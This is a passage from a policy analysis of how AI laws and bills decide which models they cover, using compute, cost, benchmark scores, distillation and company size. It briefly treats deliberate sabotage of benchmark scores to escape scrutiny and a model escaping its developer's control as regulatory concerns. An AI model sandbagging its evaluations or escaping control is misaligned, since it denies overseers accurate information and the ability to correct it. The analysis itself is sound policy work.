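The panel can approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as an outside audit, a cap on compute or compulsory insurance. Unless the company found other work for its 2,000 chips, a 60-day wait would cost nearly $8 million in rent, over two thirds of the price of the whole run. A company that loses can go to an appeals board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought it was backwards to give companies several chances. Criminal defendants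 get them because the worst error in a trial is to punish the innocent, he argued, but the worst error here is to let a dangerous model through.

If the company gets its permits and finishes training, it needs another permit to release the model to a particular set of users. The panel of judges weighs evidence that the model is "robustly aligned" (that it reliably acts as its developers intend under plausible conditions), along with plans to monitor it and shut it down. It also considers whether the model could spread by itself, speed up AI research or help with biological weapons and hacking. Evaluation results are important evidence, but no score settles the outcome. The company has to apply again if it substantially changes the model or its users.

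The 80 percent score therefore triggers only a hearing. That is a sensible use of a crude measure, much like Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter.

The timing works less well for the largest developers. A company training on 100,000 chips, as in the earlier example, passes 10^24 operations in under six hours and SB 53's threshold in 23 days, before the first monthly test. The training rubrics make sense only if such a company applies for a permit before it starts training, but the Tier 3 definition covers systems that "have" certain abilities, and an untrained system has none. The developer or the agency would have to classify the planned model by the abilities it was likely to gain. For slower runs, monthly tests are frequent enough to catch a model partway through training. Requiring a test after each doubling of compute would suit both fast and slow runs.

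A score near the threshold would also depend partly on luck. A model that would get 79 percent right on average has about a 23 percent chance of reaching 80 percent on a fresh 1,000-question test. If it is equally good on five listed benchmarks and the results are independent, it has a more than 70 percent chance of reaching 80 percent on at least one of them. This bias is towards caution, since a single result is enough to move the model up a tier, but it would still make the tier of a borderline model hard to predict.

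### The tier the agency would define

The bill does not specify what makes a system "extremely high-concern". The agency has 12 months to define the tier and 30 months to write its deployment requirements, so for up to a year and a half a system could belong to the top tier without any special conditions for its release. The bill does list what the agency should take into account:

- whether the architecture is fundamentally safe
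- whether there are mathematical proofs that the system is robustly aligned
- whether the system is "inherently unable" to help with weapons of mass destruction
- whether it is inherently unable to replicate by itself
- whether it is inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to threaten national security

Mowshowitz expected the answer to all five to be no for any system that belonged in the tier, because if a system really is unable to do these things, the agency has presumably put it in the wrong tier. The top tier is in effect a ban until somebody finds a new kind of safety evidence. Mowshowitz accepted the ban but objected that the bill did not specify the level at which it would begin.

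Evaluations are badly suited to supplying this evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds at a task less than 1 percent of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row, and that rate could still mean up to 100 successes in a million attempts. "Inherently unable" also covers every prompt, every tool and every later round of fine-tuning, and no number of failed attempts can rule out success in all of those cases.

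Developers recognise a weaker version of the problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that their published safety policies commit them to running evaluations that do not underestimate a model's full abilities.

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every case. Mowshowitz was slightly open to this, mentioning a proposal by a researcher known as Davidad for AI systems that come with proofs. The main difficulty is stating what to prove. The proof would need precise definitions of robust alignment and of the part of the world in which the system acts, and it would not cover anything those definitions leave out. Proving that a model cannot help with a weapon is harder still, because the same knowledge of chemistry or biology has harmless uses.

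### What critics said, and the replies

Mowshowitz, who broadly favoured the bill, thought its starting point of 10^24 operations was too low. It is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53 and a tenth of the EU's. At autumn 2026 prices, 10^24 operations on H100 chips cost between about $2 million and $5 million, which many start-ups can afford. Even the EU's higher threshold has worried people who work with it. Drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that collects documents on the EU's law, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have the heavier obligations. They said the 10^25 threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models.

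The complaint is much weaker for this bill than it would be for a law with one tier. Crossing 10^24 operations requires a developer to register and run a monthly test, and most developers who train at that scale run benchmarks anyway. A low threshold also allows for improvements in algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then in ten years 10^24 operations will do about what 10^27 do now. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which probably fell below SB 53's threshold, would have been in Tier 2 with nearly ten times the required compute, and its scores would then have decided whether it went higher. Of the bills discussed so far, this one deals most directly with capable models that use little compute. The drawback is that it produces a large number of registrations, which an agency has to read.

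The choice of benchmarks is harder to defend. When the Center first suggested using test scores in 2023, critics pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 already scored above 70 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and were not remotely dangerous. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reported that Google advertised a score of 90.0 percent for its Gemini model and Meta about 82 for the latest Llama. If the bill's list included MMLU, both would have passed the threshold. A clause for existing systems would have spared them, but most of their successors would have been above the threshold from the start. Judged on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam on similar material, the far more able V4-Pro would have stayed in Tier 2, below these weaker models, because it scored 73.5 percent after pretraining.

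An 80 percent threshold on an exam also doesn't correspond to any particular level of danger. Like any fixed score, it goes out of date, at a pace that differs from test to test. The bill's second route into Tier 3, closeness to the frontier, avoids this problem because it moves with the best models. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration's voluntary framework of August 2026 similarly covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. But as the frontier advances, an old model drops out of that part of the bill's definition while remaining as dangerous as before. The agency could then keep it in Tier 3 only by finding, through an evaluation, that it has a dangerous ability.

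The bill makes it a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison, to deliberately sabotage a benchmark score to reduce scrutiny. Mowshowitz thought this should be a felony, since it amounts to lying on the application. The offence depends on motive, so it would not apply to a company like Moonshot, which filtered its training data to limit misuse. The filtering would not have changed the tier anyway, because Moonshot's model scored above 80 percent on the hacking test with and without it.

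Critics on the right cared more about who could change the tier thresholds than about where they were set. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal "abjectly unconstitutional" and a system of prior restraint, which stops speech before anyone has heard it. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions to permits and halt research if a permitted model "proves too competent". He also argued that the Administrator can easily tighten the rules but has difficulty loosening them.

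The bill's text supports much of this. A court could not set aside a rule that made a definition stricter without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. The yearly review of the Tier 3 thresholds covers whether they are adequate, and Mowshowitz wanted it to cover whether they are necessary as well. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could issue a new one that changed a single threshold by 20 percent, and the new rule would not count as substantially the same. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, wanted this clause removed. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a repost of the same analysis, counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal law and thought so many untested measures in one bill would create too many points of failure.

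The ratchet matters for the tiers because two of the initial triggers were bound to become outdated. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold of 10^24 operations, while rising scores among ordinary models are a reason to raise the 80 percent benchmark threshold or replace the tests. An agency that can easily do only the first would bring more and more harmless models into the permit system.

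There is a case for letting officials interpret the rules. Mowshowitz doubted that any purely technical rule would survive a laboratory determined to get around it, so a rule that officials can't interpret has to be much stricter to give the same protection. The bill also states that Congress intends to delegate decisions of great economic or political weight. That may help in court, because the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes such decisions. The statement doesn't address the worry about favouritism, which Mowshowitz shared. One scoring factor is the applicant's "reputation", and an administration could use it to refuse a permit to a company it disliked.

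Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied to Chilson in July 2024 in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. He wrote that the bill's emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, not six as Chilson had written. He added that open-source projects would be exempt from application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly to them. These corrections of detail are useful, but the letter does not address the panels' discretion over ordinary permits. The rubrics are the larger obstacle for open-weight models, because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot trace its users, shut it down or prevent later changes, and so would score badly on several of the deployment criteria.

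Chilson and Green-Lowe also disagreed about specialised models. Chilson wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. In Mowshowitz's account, weather forecasting is one of the uses that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. The form is a much lighter burden than a hearing, so Green-Lowe was right about the practical effect, but it is still an application and not quite an exemption.

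A more serious worry is that a dangerous model could pass as a narrow one. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, gave the example of a model built to predict supply and demand, which might do the job best by learning to forecast much of what happens on Earth. Mowshowitz argued that the fast track should depend on a system's underlying abilities, not its stated use. The benchmarks would not help here, because a model trained only on biological sequences may be unable to read an exam question, so it would never score 80 percent on a general test even if it could design a dangerous virus. The Tier 3 definition covers such a model because its ability poses a major security risk, but the monthly test would not reveal that ability, so an official would have to notice it.

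### The Responsible AI Act of 2025

The Center replaced the bill a year later with the Responsible AI Act, stressing its "targeted scope" in a release of 29 April 2025 (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The new bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who build narrow AI with limited applications. It defines "high-compute AI developer", along with "high-performance AI chip" and "major AI hardware cluster". The trigger now applies to the developer instead of the model, and only a few companies could cross the new threshold, whereas start-ups could cross the old one.

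At $2.74 an hour, $1 billion rents enough H100 time for 2 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 operations, several hundred times the old minimum for Tier 2. The bill's definition of a frontier model also uses 10^26 operations in some cases. A critic objected that fixed figures like this would first cover too many models and later, as algorithms improved, perhaps none of the dangerous ones. The Center replied that the Administrator has "full power" to make rules, including changing any technical threshold so that it continues to protect against major security risks, and that the bill lists gains in algorithmic efficiency among the reasons for such changes.

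That reply is correct about the text, but it leaves the problem to an agency that would have less information than its predecessor in the 2024 bill. That bill would have given officials a list of everyone training above 10^24 operations and a monthly score for each model. According to the Center, the 2025 bill instead has a team of government experts who track trends in AI. The team might well notice a model like V4-Pro, which CAISI tested without any registration. But it would have to rely on published models and voluntary cooperation, so it might miss a company that kept a capable model to itself.

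Private auditors take over much of the work that the 2024 bill gave to judges. Before a developer of a frontier system can get a deployment permit, independent auditors must confirm that its safeguards are adequate to prevent catastrophe. The new agency, now called the Frontier AI Administration, reviews the audit and can require more safeguards before it issues the permit. Under the 2024 bill, outside evaluators advised a panel that did its own scoring. The auditors' new role resembles that of the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers.

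This change avoids some of the trouble with the old top tier, because an auditor who judges safeguards does not have to show that a model is unable to do harm. A capable model can pass if its developer keeps it secure and controls who uses it. The auditor must still evaluate what the model can do, even though no score triggers the evaluation, since safeguards that suit a weak model may be useless for a strong one. The evaluation also comes later, because the release describes permits only for deployment, while the 2024 bill also required one for training. Security standards for data centres would apply earlier, but an incident like the Hugging Face break-in could happen before any auditor had examined the system.

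## Combined triggers

SB 1047 covered a model only if it passed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies that pass a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. Under the Responsible Advanced AI Act, a high benchmark score can place a model in a higher tier than its compute alone would.

Adding a condition to a trigger narrows its scope or leaves it unchanged if a model must meet every condition, and widens it or leaves it unchanged if meeting any one is enough. Under a presumption, meeting one condition classifies the model provisionally, and the developer can overturn the classification only by proving something about the model.

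Suppose there are 10 dangerous models and 500 harmless ones. A compute trigger catches 8 of the dangerous models and 50 of the harmless ones, and a capability test catches 7 dangerous and 50 harmless. If the two triggers' errors are independent, a rule that requires both will on average cover between five and six dangerous models and only 5 harmless ones. A rule that accepts either will cover more than nine dangerous models, but also 95 harmless ones. Because dangerous models are rare, the wider rule is hard to justify unless the duty is light.

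In practice, the errors of different conditions are seldom independent, and combining closely related conditions adds little. At autumn 2026 rental prices, SB 1047's dollar condition would have excluded no model that met its compute condition. If meeting either condition had been enough, the dollar condition would have set the effective threshold, between 2 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^25 operations.

Whether a law joins its conditions with "and" or "or" also affects how easily a developer can avoid it. If the law requires both conditions, a developer needs to stay below only one threshold and will pick whichever is easier to avoid. If either condition is enough, the developer must stay below both. LawAI, a legal research group, commented on the draft report of the California working group that studied frontier models after Newsom's veto. It suggested judging a definition by how well it tracks risk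 and resists circumvention, how clear it is, and whether it can be changed. Accepting either condition makes a law harder to circumvent, but a company must then measure several things to know whether the law covers it. LawAI called compute an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. It also wanted thresholds paired with exemptions and tiered duties.

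### Either condition is enough

The early drafts of SB 1047 worked this way, with the similar-capability clause as the alternative to 10^26 operations. The clause fixed its capability standard at the 2024 level, so as algorithms improved it would have covered models trained with less compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match the 2024 standard with 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028.

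In June 2024, Senator Wiener changed the definition to require both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost. Mowshowitz called the change "The Big Flip" and concluded that the compute condition no longer had any effect in practice, because he expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of that year. He cited a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that put the price at $70 million, or $110 million on older chips.

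Mowshowitz's timing was wrong, because the same number of operations still cost $217 million or more on rented H100s in autumn 2026. He also thought the practical loss might be small, because a company that spent only $100 million in 2026 would be behind somebody with a larger model, so it could have claimed the limited duty exemption and avoided most of the duties anyway. That argument no longer applied once the Assembly committee deleted the exemption later the same month.

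The change let academics and small businesses see at once that the bill did not apply to them. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, which found the bill reasonable overall, had also suggested simpler criteria for covered models.

A broader version of the same idea came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) responded to a plan by a bipartisan group of senators. It proposed that a general-purpose model should need an independent audit and a licence before distribution if it passed any one of these thresholds:

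- 10^25 operations of training compute
- 100 billion parameters
- 2 trillion tokens of training data
- a set score on a specified benchmark or risk assessment

The Institute reasoned that a single proxy for danger will miss models as training becomes more efficient, and that developers can game it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro supports this. Its pretraining fell slightly short of the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, but its 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens were each about 16 times the Institute's thresholds for those measures. The model would therefore have met two of the three input conditions without anyone having to test it.

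The weakness of this approach is its loosest condition. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the compute threshold, and costs roughly $190,000 to $450,000 on H100s at $2.74 an hour. The model would be weak by 2026 standards, but its developer would need an audit and a licence because of the token count alone. Token counts were already a poor measure of ability in 2024, because a tiny model can be trained on as much text as a large one. A bad condition does more damage when meeting any one condition is enough than when a model must meet them all, since the other conditions would then have excluded this model.

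The benchmark condition was the one most closely tied to danger, but the Institute conceded that it was not ready, because no established benchmark could determine a model's capacity for hazardous behaviour without extensive testing across several measures. The proposal therefore gave exact figures for the three inputs but none for the benchmark score.

### A presumption that the provider can rebut

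The EU's AI Act places a general-purpose model in its upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 provisionally presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

The provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before a planned training run begins. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier.

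This resembles the limited duty exemption in the April draft of SB 1047, since in both cases compute creates the classification and evidence about the model can remove it. Under the AI Act a public body judges the evidence, while the SB 1047 draft left that to the developer.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which gives some providers an obvious argument against the presumption. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and it scores well behind the leaders on every major test. The presumption then looks false under the Act's own definition. Dozens of companies may soon be in this position, because the largest runs are now far above 10^25. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few rebuttals. If many providers made this argument, the Commission would have to examine many models or raise the threshold,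 which the Act allows. Arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities is harder than arguing that it trails the leaders, because failed tests are weak evidence that an ability is absent.

The Act also works in the other direction. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII to the Act lists what it must consider:

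- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as estimated cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 business users in the EU have registered
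- the number of registered end users

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article on laws that classify models by compute, lists several of the Annex's measures as alternatives to compute, including benchmarks, parameters and user numbers. The Annex has the advantage that no single measure decides the outcome. A model with few parameters can still qualify on its test results, and the Commission can ignore a high token count in a weak model. The disadvantage is that a provider below the threshold cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate its model. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

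Two of the criteria concern popularity, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They fit better with the Act's broader idea of systemic risk, which includes harm to public health, security and society from a model that many businesses depend on. They don't help identify a dangerous open-weight model, because people can download the weights without registering.

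Neither route appears to have produced a public decision by early December 2026. A rebuttal could succeed or fail without the public knowing, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of upper-tier models but not providers' arguments. The Act's procedure for correcting mistakes is the most complete of any law discussed here, but it is largely untried. It is unknown how much work it would take to designate a model over its provider's objections.

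### Compute joined to purpose

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that combined compute with a model's purpose. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were available to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose with broad abilities or built for biology, chemistry, radioactive or nuclear work, or cyber operations. An Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have reviewed these models before deployment.

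The middle condition sensibly narrows the compute trigger. A very large weather model or a model for driving cars would have been outside the bill, so its developer would not have needed an exemption. The test is also fairly easy to apply because it depends on subject matter, not the developer's motive. A model that designs proteins produces outputs relating to biology even if its developer only wants to make new medicines.

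However, it does not help with the specialised models that worried Newsom, because the 10^26 threshold applies to them too. No publicly known biology model came near it, so the clause on dangerous subjects would have covered no models at the time.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general threshold and a much lower one, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The second threshold was lower because a specialised model needs less compute to become good at its one subject. A run of 10^23 operations costs about $220,000 at the H100 price and 35 percent of rated speed, so the threshold would have covered university laboratories, but the order only required developers to report.

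Read literally, the Senate bill's third condition would not have covered a model before release, when the office was supposed to review it, because nobody outside the company can use the model at that point. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a training run, which shows that the drafters meant to cover unreleased models. A court would probably have followed that intention, but a company that kept a powerful model for its own use would have benefited from the literal reading.

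The bill also used compute to define a "covered data center", which had fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, about what 100,000 H100 chips provide. Running at 15 to 35 percent of that maximum, such a site would take 33 to 77 days to train a model that reached the bill's threshold.

Romney's bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Only Congress could have adopted those changes. The bill lapsed two weeks after Romney introduced it, when that Congress ended.

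### Distillation clauses

The RAISE Act as New York's Legislature passed it also used an "either" rule. A model could qualify as a frontier model by meeting the compute and cost thresholds or by meeting the distillation clause, with its $5 million minimum, so a small model could qualify because it was distilled from a frontier model.

Besides requiring similar capabilities, the act's text in AGORA's archive defined distillation as a supervised learning technique, in which a model learns from examples with the right answers attached. A developer that used the stronger teacher model only to grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that this was not distillation. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher, so the definition did not cover a company that copied a competitor's abilities into a model of the same size.

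The clause also covered only one generation of distillation. It applied to models distilled from a frontier model "as defined in paragraph (a)", meaning one that had itself passed 10^26 operations and $100 million. If a company distilled such a model for $9 million and then distilled the result into a third model for $6 million, the second model would be a frontier model but the third would not, even if it kept most of the original model's ability. The clause would also not have covered a model distilled from V4-Pro, because V4-Pro did not meet the thresholds.

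The act also addressed distillation through the developer of the teacher model. A large developer's safety protocol had to describe how it would test whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This may have been more practical than trying to find student models afterwards, because the teacher's developer is already in scope and can limit who extracts outputs from its model.

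Neither provision survived the chapter amendment, so the law no longer covers small models because of where their ability came from.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, proposes federal duties for developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 training operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that the rules should apply "only" to such companies.

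This rule combines a low compute threshold with a high company-size threshold, which a company can meet through either revenue or spending. Because spending counts, the rule can cover well-funded laboratories without revenue, which SB 53's heavier duties miss. It would still not cover a laboratory that spent $900 million a year and had no revenue.

Anthropic bases the thresholds on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It adds that the compute needed may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. One of the framework's duties already depends on capability. A covered developer must publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and abilities, when it releases a model that is materially more capable in a listed risk area than any it has released before. It must also publish one when it releases a model with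 materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The developer therefore has to compare a new model with its earlier ones to know whether it owes a system card.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it translated the framework into legislative language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft kept the 10^25 threshold. The next day David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

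Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the leading models are associated with about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that large laboratories would have an advantage because they could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

The objection is right about compute. A run of 10^25 operations costs between $22 million and $51 million on rented H100s, which a well-funded start-up can pay. But the objection leaves out the second condition. If the draft kept the framework's size test, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $50 million model would have had no duties under it. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for exempting start-ups and smaller companies, and the size test in its own framework exempts them too.

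The word "eventually" makes Sacks's argument stronger. The framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation but not for the growth of the industry, and every year more companies will earn that much from AI. Many of them sell products built on other companies' models. If such a company fine-tuned a downloaded model that someone else had trained with more than 10^25 operations, the phrase "develop AI models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP" could be read to include it. Counting a company's own operations separately from those it inherited would remove most of this worry and would be a smaller change than raising the threshold.

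Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the draft as too weak, mostly because of its duties. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The draft also does not let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The framework had recommended that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year.

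The draft also had a trigger for government action against a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Requiring all of these conditions makes the trigger very narrow. The government might be unable to act against a model that could plainly help build a weapon because nobody could show that an attack was imminent.

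Cimino promised to revise the draft's preemption provision, which would override state laws. He called its wording "not precise enough" and wanted to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He offered further discussion of the power to block models and the size of harm that counts. None of the four criticisms he answered concerned the compute threshold, which Sacks was still attacking six weeks later.

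### Five models under five rules

Applying each combination to the same five invented models below shows how the combinations differ. Costs assume the H100 price of $2.74 an hour and 35 percent of rated speed, except for the second model.

- Large and expensive: a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations for about $650 million, by a company with billions in revenue. It scores 92 percent on its best benchmark.
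- Large but cheap: a general-purpose model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million, by a start-up with $200 million in revenue. This assumes computing at about a third of the autumn 2026 price. It scores 85 percent.
- Mid-sized with strong biology skills: a general-purpose model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations for $13 million. It scores 70 percent on general tests and 84 percent on a biology test.
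- Distilled: a smaller general-purpose model that the first company trained on the outputs of its large one, with 4 × 10^24 operations for about $9 million. It is nearly as able as its teacher and scores 88 percent.
- Small and specialised: a model trained only on biological sequences, with 5 × 10^23 operations for about $1 million. It can design dangerous proteins but cannot answer an exam question.

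| Model | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Responsible Advanced AI Act | RAISE Act as passed | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and expensive | Covered | Covered, heavier duties | Tier 3 | Covered | Upper tier by presumption |
| Large but cheap | Not covered | Covered, lighter duties | Tier 3 | Not covered | Upper tier by presumption |
| Mid-sized, strong in biology | Not covered | Not covered | Tier 3 if the agency lists a biology test, otherwise Tier 2 | Not covered | Upper tier only if designated |
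| Distilled | Not covered | Not covered | Tier 3 | Covered | Upper tier only if designated |
| Small and specialised | Not covered | Not covered | Tier 1 at first | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 1047 misses four of the five cases. Its cost condition excludes the large but cheap model, which is about as dangerous as its size suggests, and nothing in the final text covers the other three. The similar-capability clause in the earlier drafts would have covered the distilled model, and a compute threshold alone would have covered the cheap one. SB 53 drops the cost condition and so covers the cheap model, but the start-up that developed it has only the lighter duties. SB 53 also misses every model below 10^26 operations.

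RAISE as passed covers the distilled model but not the cheap one. It covers the distilled model only because the first company made it. A newcomer that spent $9 million on the same model would not have been a large developer.

The Responsible Advanced AI Act misses only the specialised model. Its low compute threshold brings in the other four for monthly testing, and their scores then determine their tiers. For the mid-sized model, the result depends on which tests the agency chooses. If the list included only general exams, the model's 70 percent score would leave it in Tier 2 unless an official noticed its skill in biology. The EU's rule depends even more on official attention, because neither the mid-sized model nor the distilled one has to register with anyone while its provider believes it is below the upper tier.

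None of the five rules covers the small specialised model. The Responsible Advanced AI Act's definitions would put it in Tier 3 if its capabilities were known, but a Tier 1 developer has no duty to test for them. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, even though the criteria mention biological sequences. The model would have fallen below the compute threshold in the Senate's 2024 bill. Of the rules discussed here, only Biden's revoked executive order would have covered it, through a separate threshold for biological data.

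The two federal proposals from advocates and industry are at opposite ends of the range in how many models they cover. The Future of Life Institute's list would cover all four general-purpose models on token count alone, assuming they were trained on amounts of text typical for their size. Anthropic's framework would cover only the first, because the start-up is too small and the remaining three used too little compute.

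The developer of a harmless weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $435 million would have had the full duties under SB 1047 and RAISE as passed, because both applied to any AI model of sufficient size and cost. The model is outside SB 53 and the upper tier of the EU's AI Act, which cover only general-purpose models, and it would have been outside the Senate bill. Under the Responsible Advanced AI Act, the developer would have filled in a short form.

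## Evaluation as a duty instead of a trigger: SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use compute to decide which developers they cover and company size to decide how many duties each one has. Larger companies must evaluate their models' capabilities, but a model that turns out to be dangerous stays in the same tier. The consequences depend on the promises its developer has made and, in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, on the findings of an outside assessor.

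### SB 53's two tiers

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists seven required items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the forms of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these concerns danger, so a developer can complete the report without running any safety tests. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

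A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, how it tests models against them, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. It must also explain how the company reviews those results before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. A large developer's transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

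SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it does not set a capability threshold, name a test or define a passing result. A company could probably comply by saying only that it uses outside evaluators now and then. Charlie Bullock of LawAI reports in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies by publishing a framework that covers its safeguards in cursory, general terms, and argues that California has no realistic way to demand more.

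The penalties are also limited. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report breaks the law but risks no civil penalty under this provision. The state might enforce the requirement another way, such as through California's general unfair competition law, but the lower tier's reporting duties are close to voluntary.

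### When a model crosses a threshold its developer wrote

Suppose a large developer's framework limits sales to vetted customers if a model completes a simulated network attack in at least half of its attempts. A new model completes the attack in 7 of 10 attempts. SB 53 requires the company to comply with its own framework, so it must now vet its customers, and the Attorney General can sue if it sells to everyone. The result does not move the model into another legal class, and the company does not need anyone's permission to release it. The company must also summarise the assessment in its transparency report, which gives outsiders a chance to notice if its sales break the rule.

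The company can also change its framework. SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not require advance notice or approval. The company could raise the threshold to 80 percent on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change a month later. Until then, its website would show a framework it no longer followed, and claiming to comply with that framework could count as a materially misleading statement, which the law forbids. That prohibition is probably the strongest check on amendments made for convenience. Companies can also have honest reasons to amend, as Anthropic's changes to its own thresholds showed, and a law that froze the first version would discourage them from learning.

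A company can avoid the problem altogether by writing a vaguer framework. If it promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" when a model shows advanced cyber skills, a score of 7 out of 10 creates almost no enforceable duty. The developer with the most precise thresholds therefore takes on the most legal risk, while one with a framework like xAI's takes on very little. The maximum fine of $1 million is too small to change this much, since it is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in the tier.

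Enforcement also requires someone to find out that a company broke its promise. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". The whistleblower provisions are better designed than this criticism suggests. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, who would know that a model had scored 7 out of 10. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints and monthly updates on its response.

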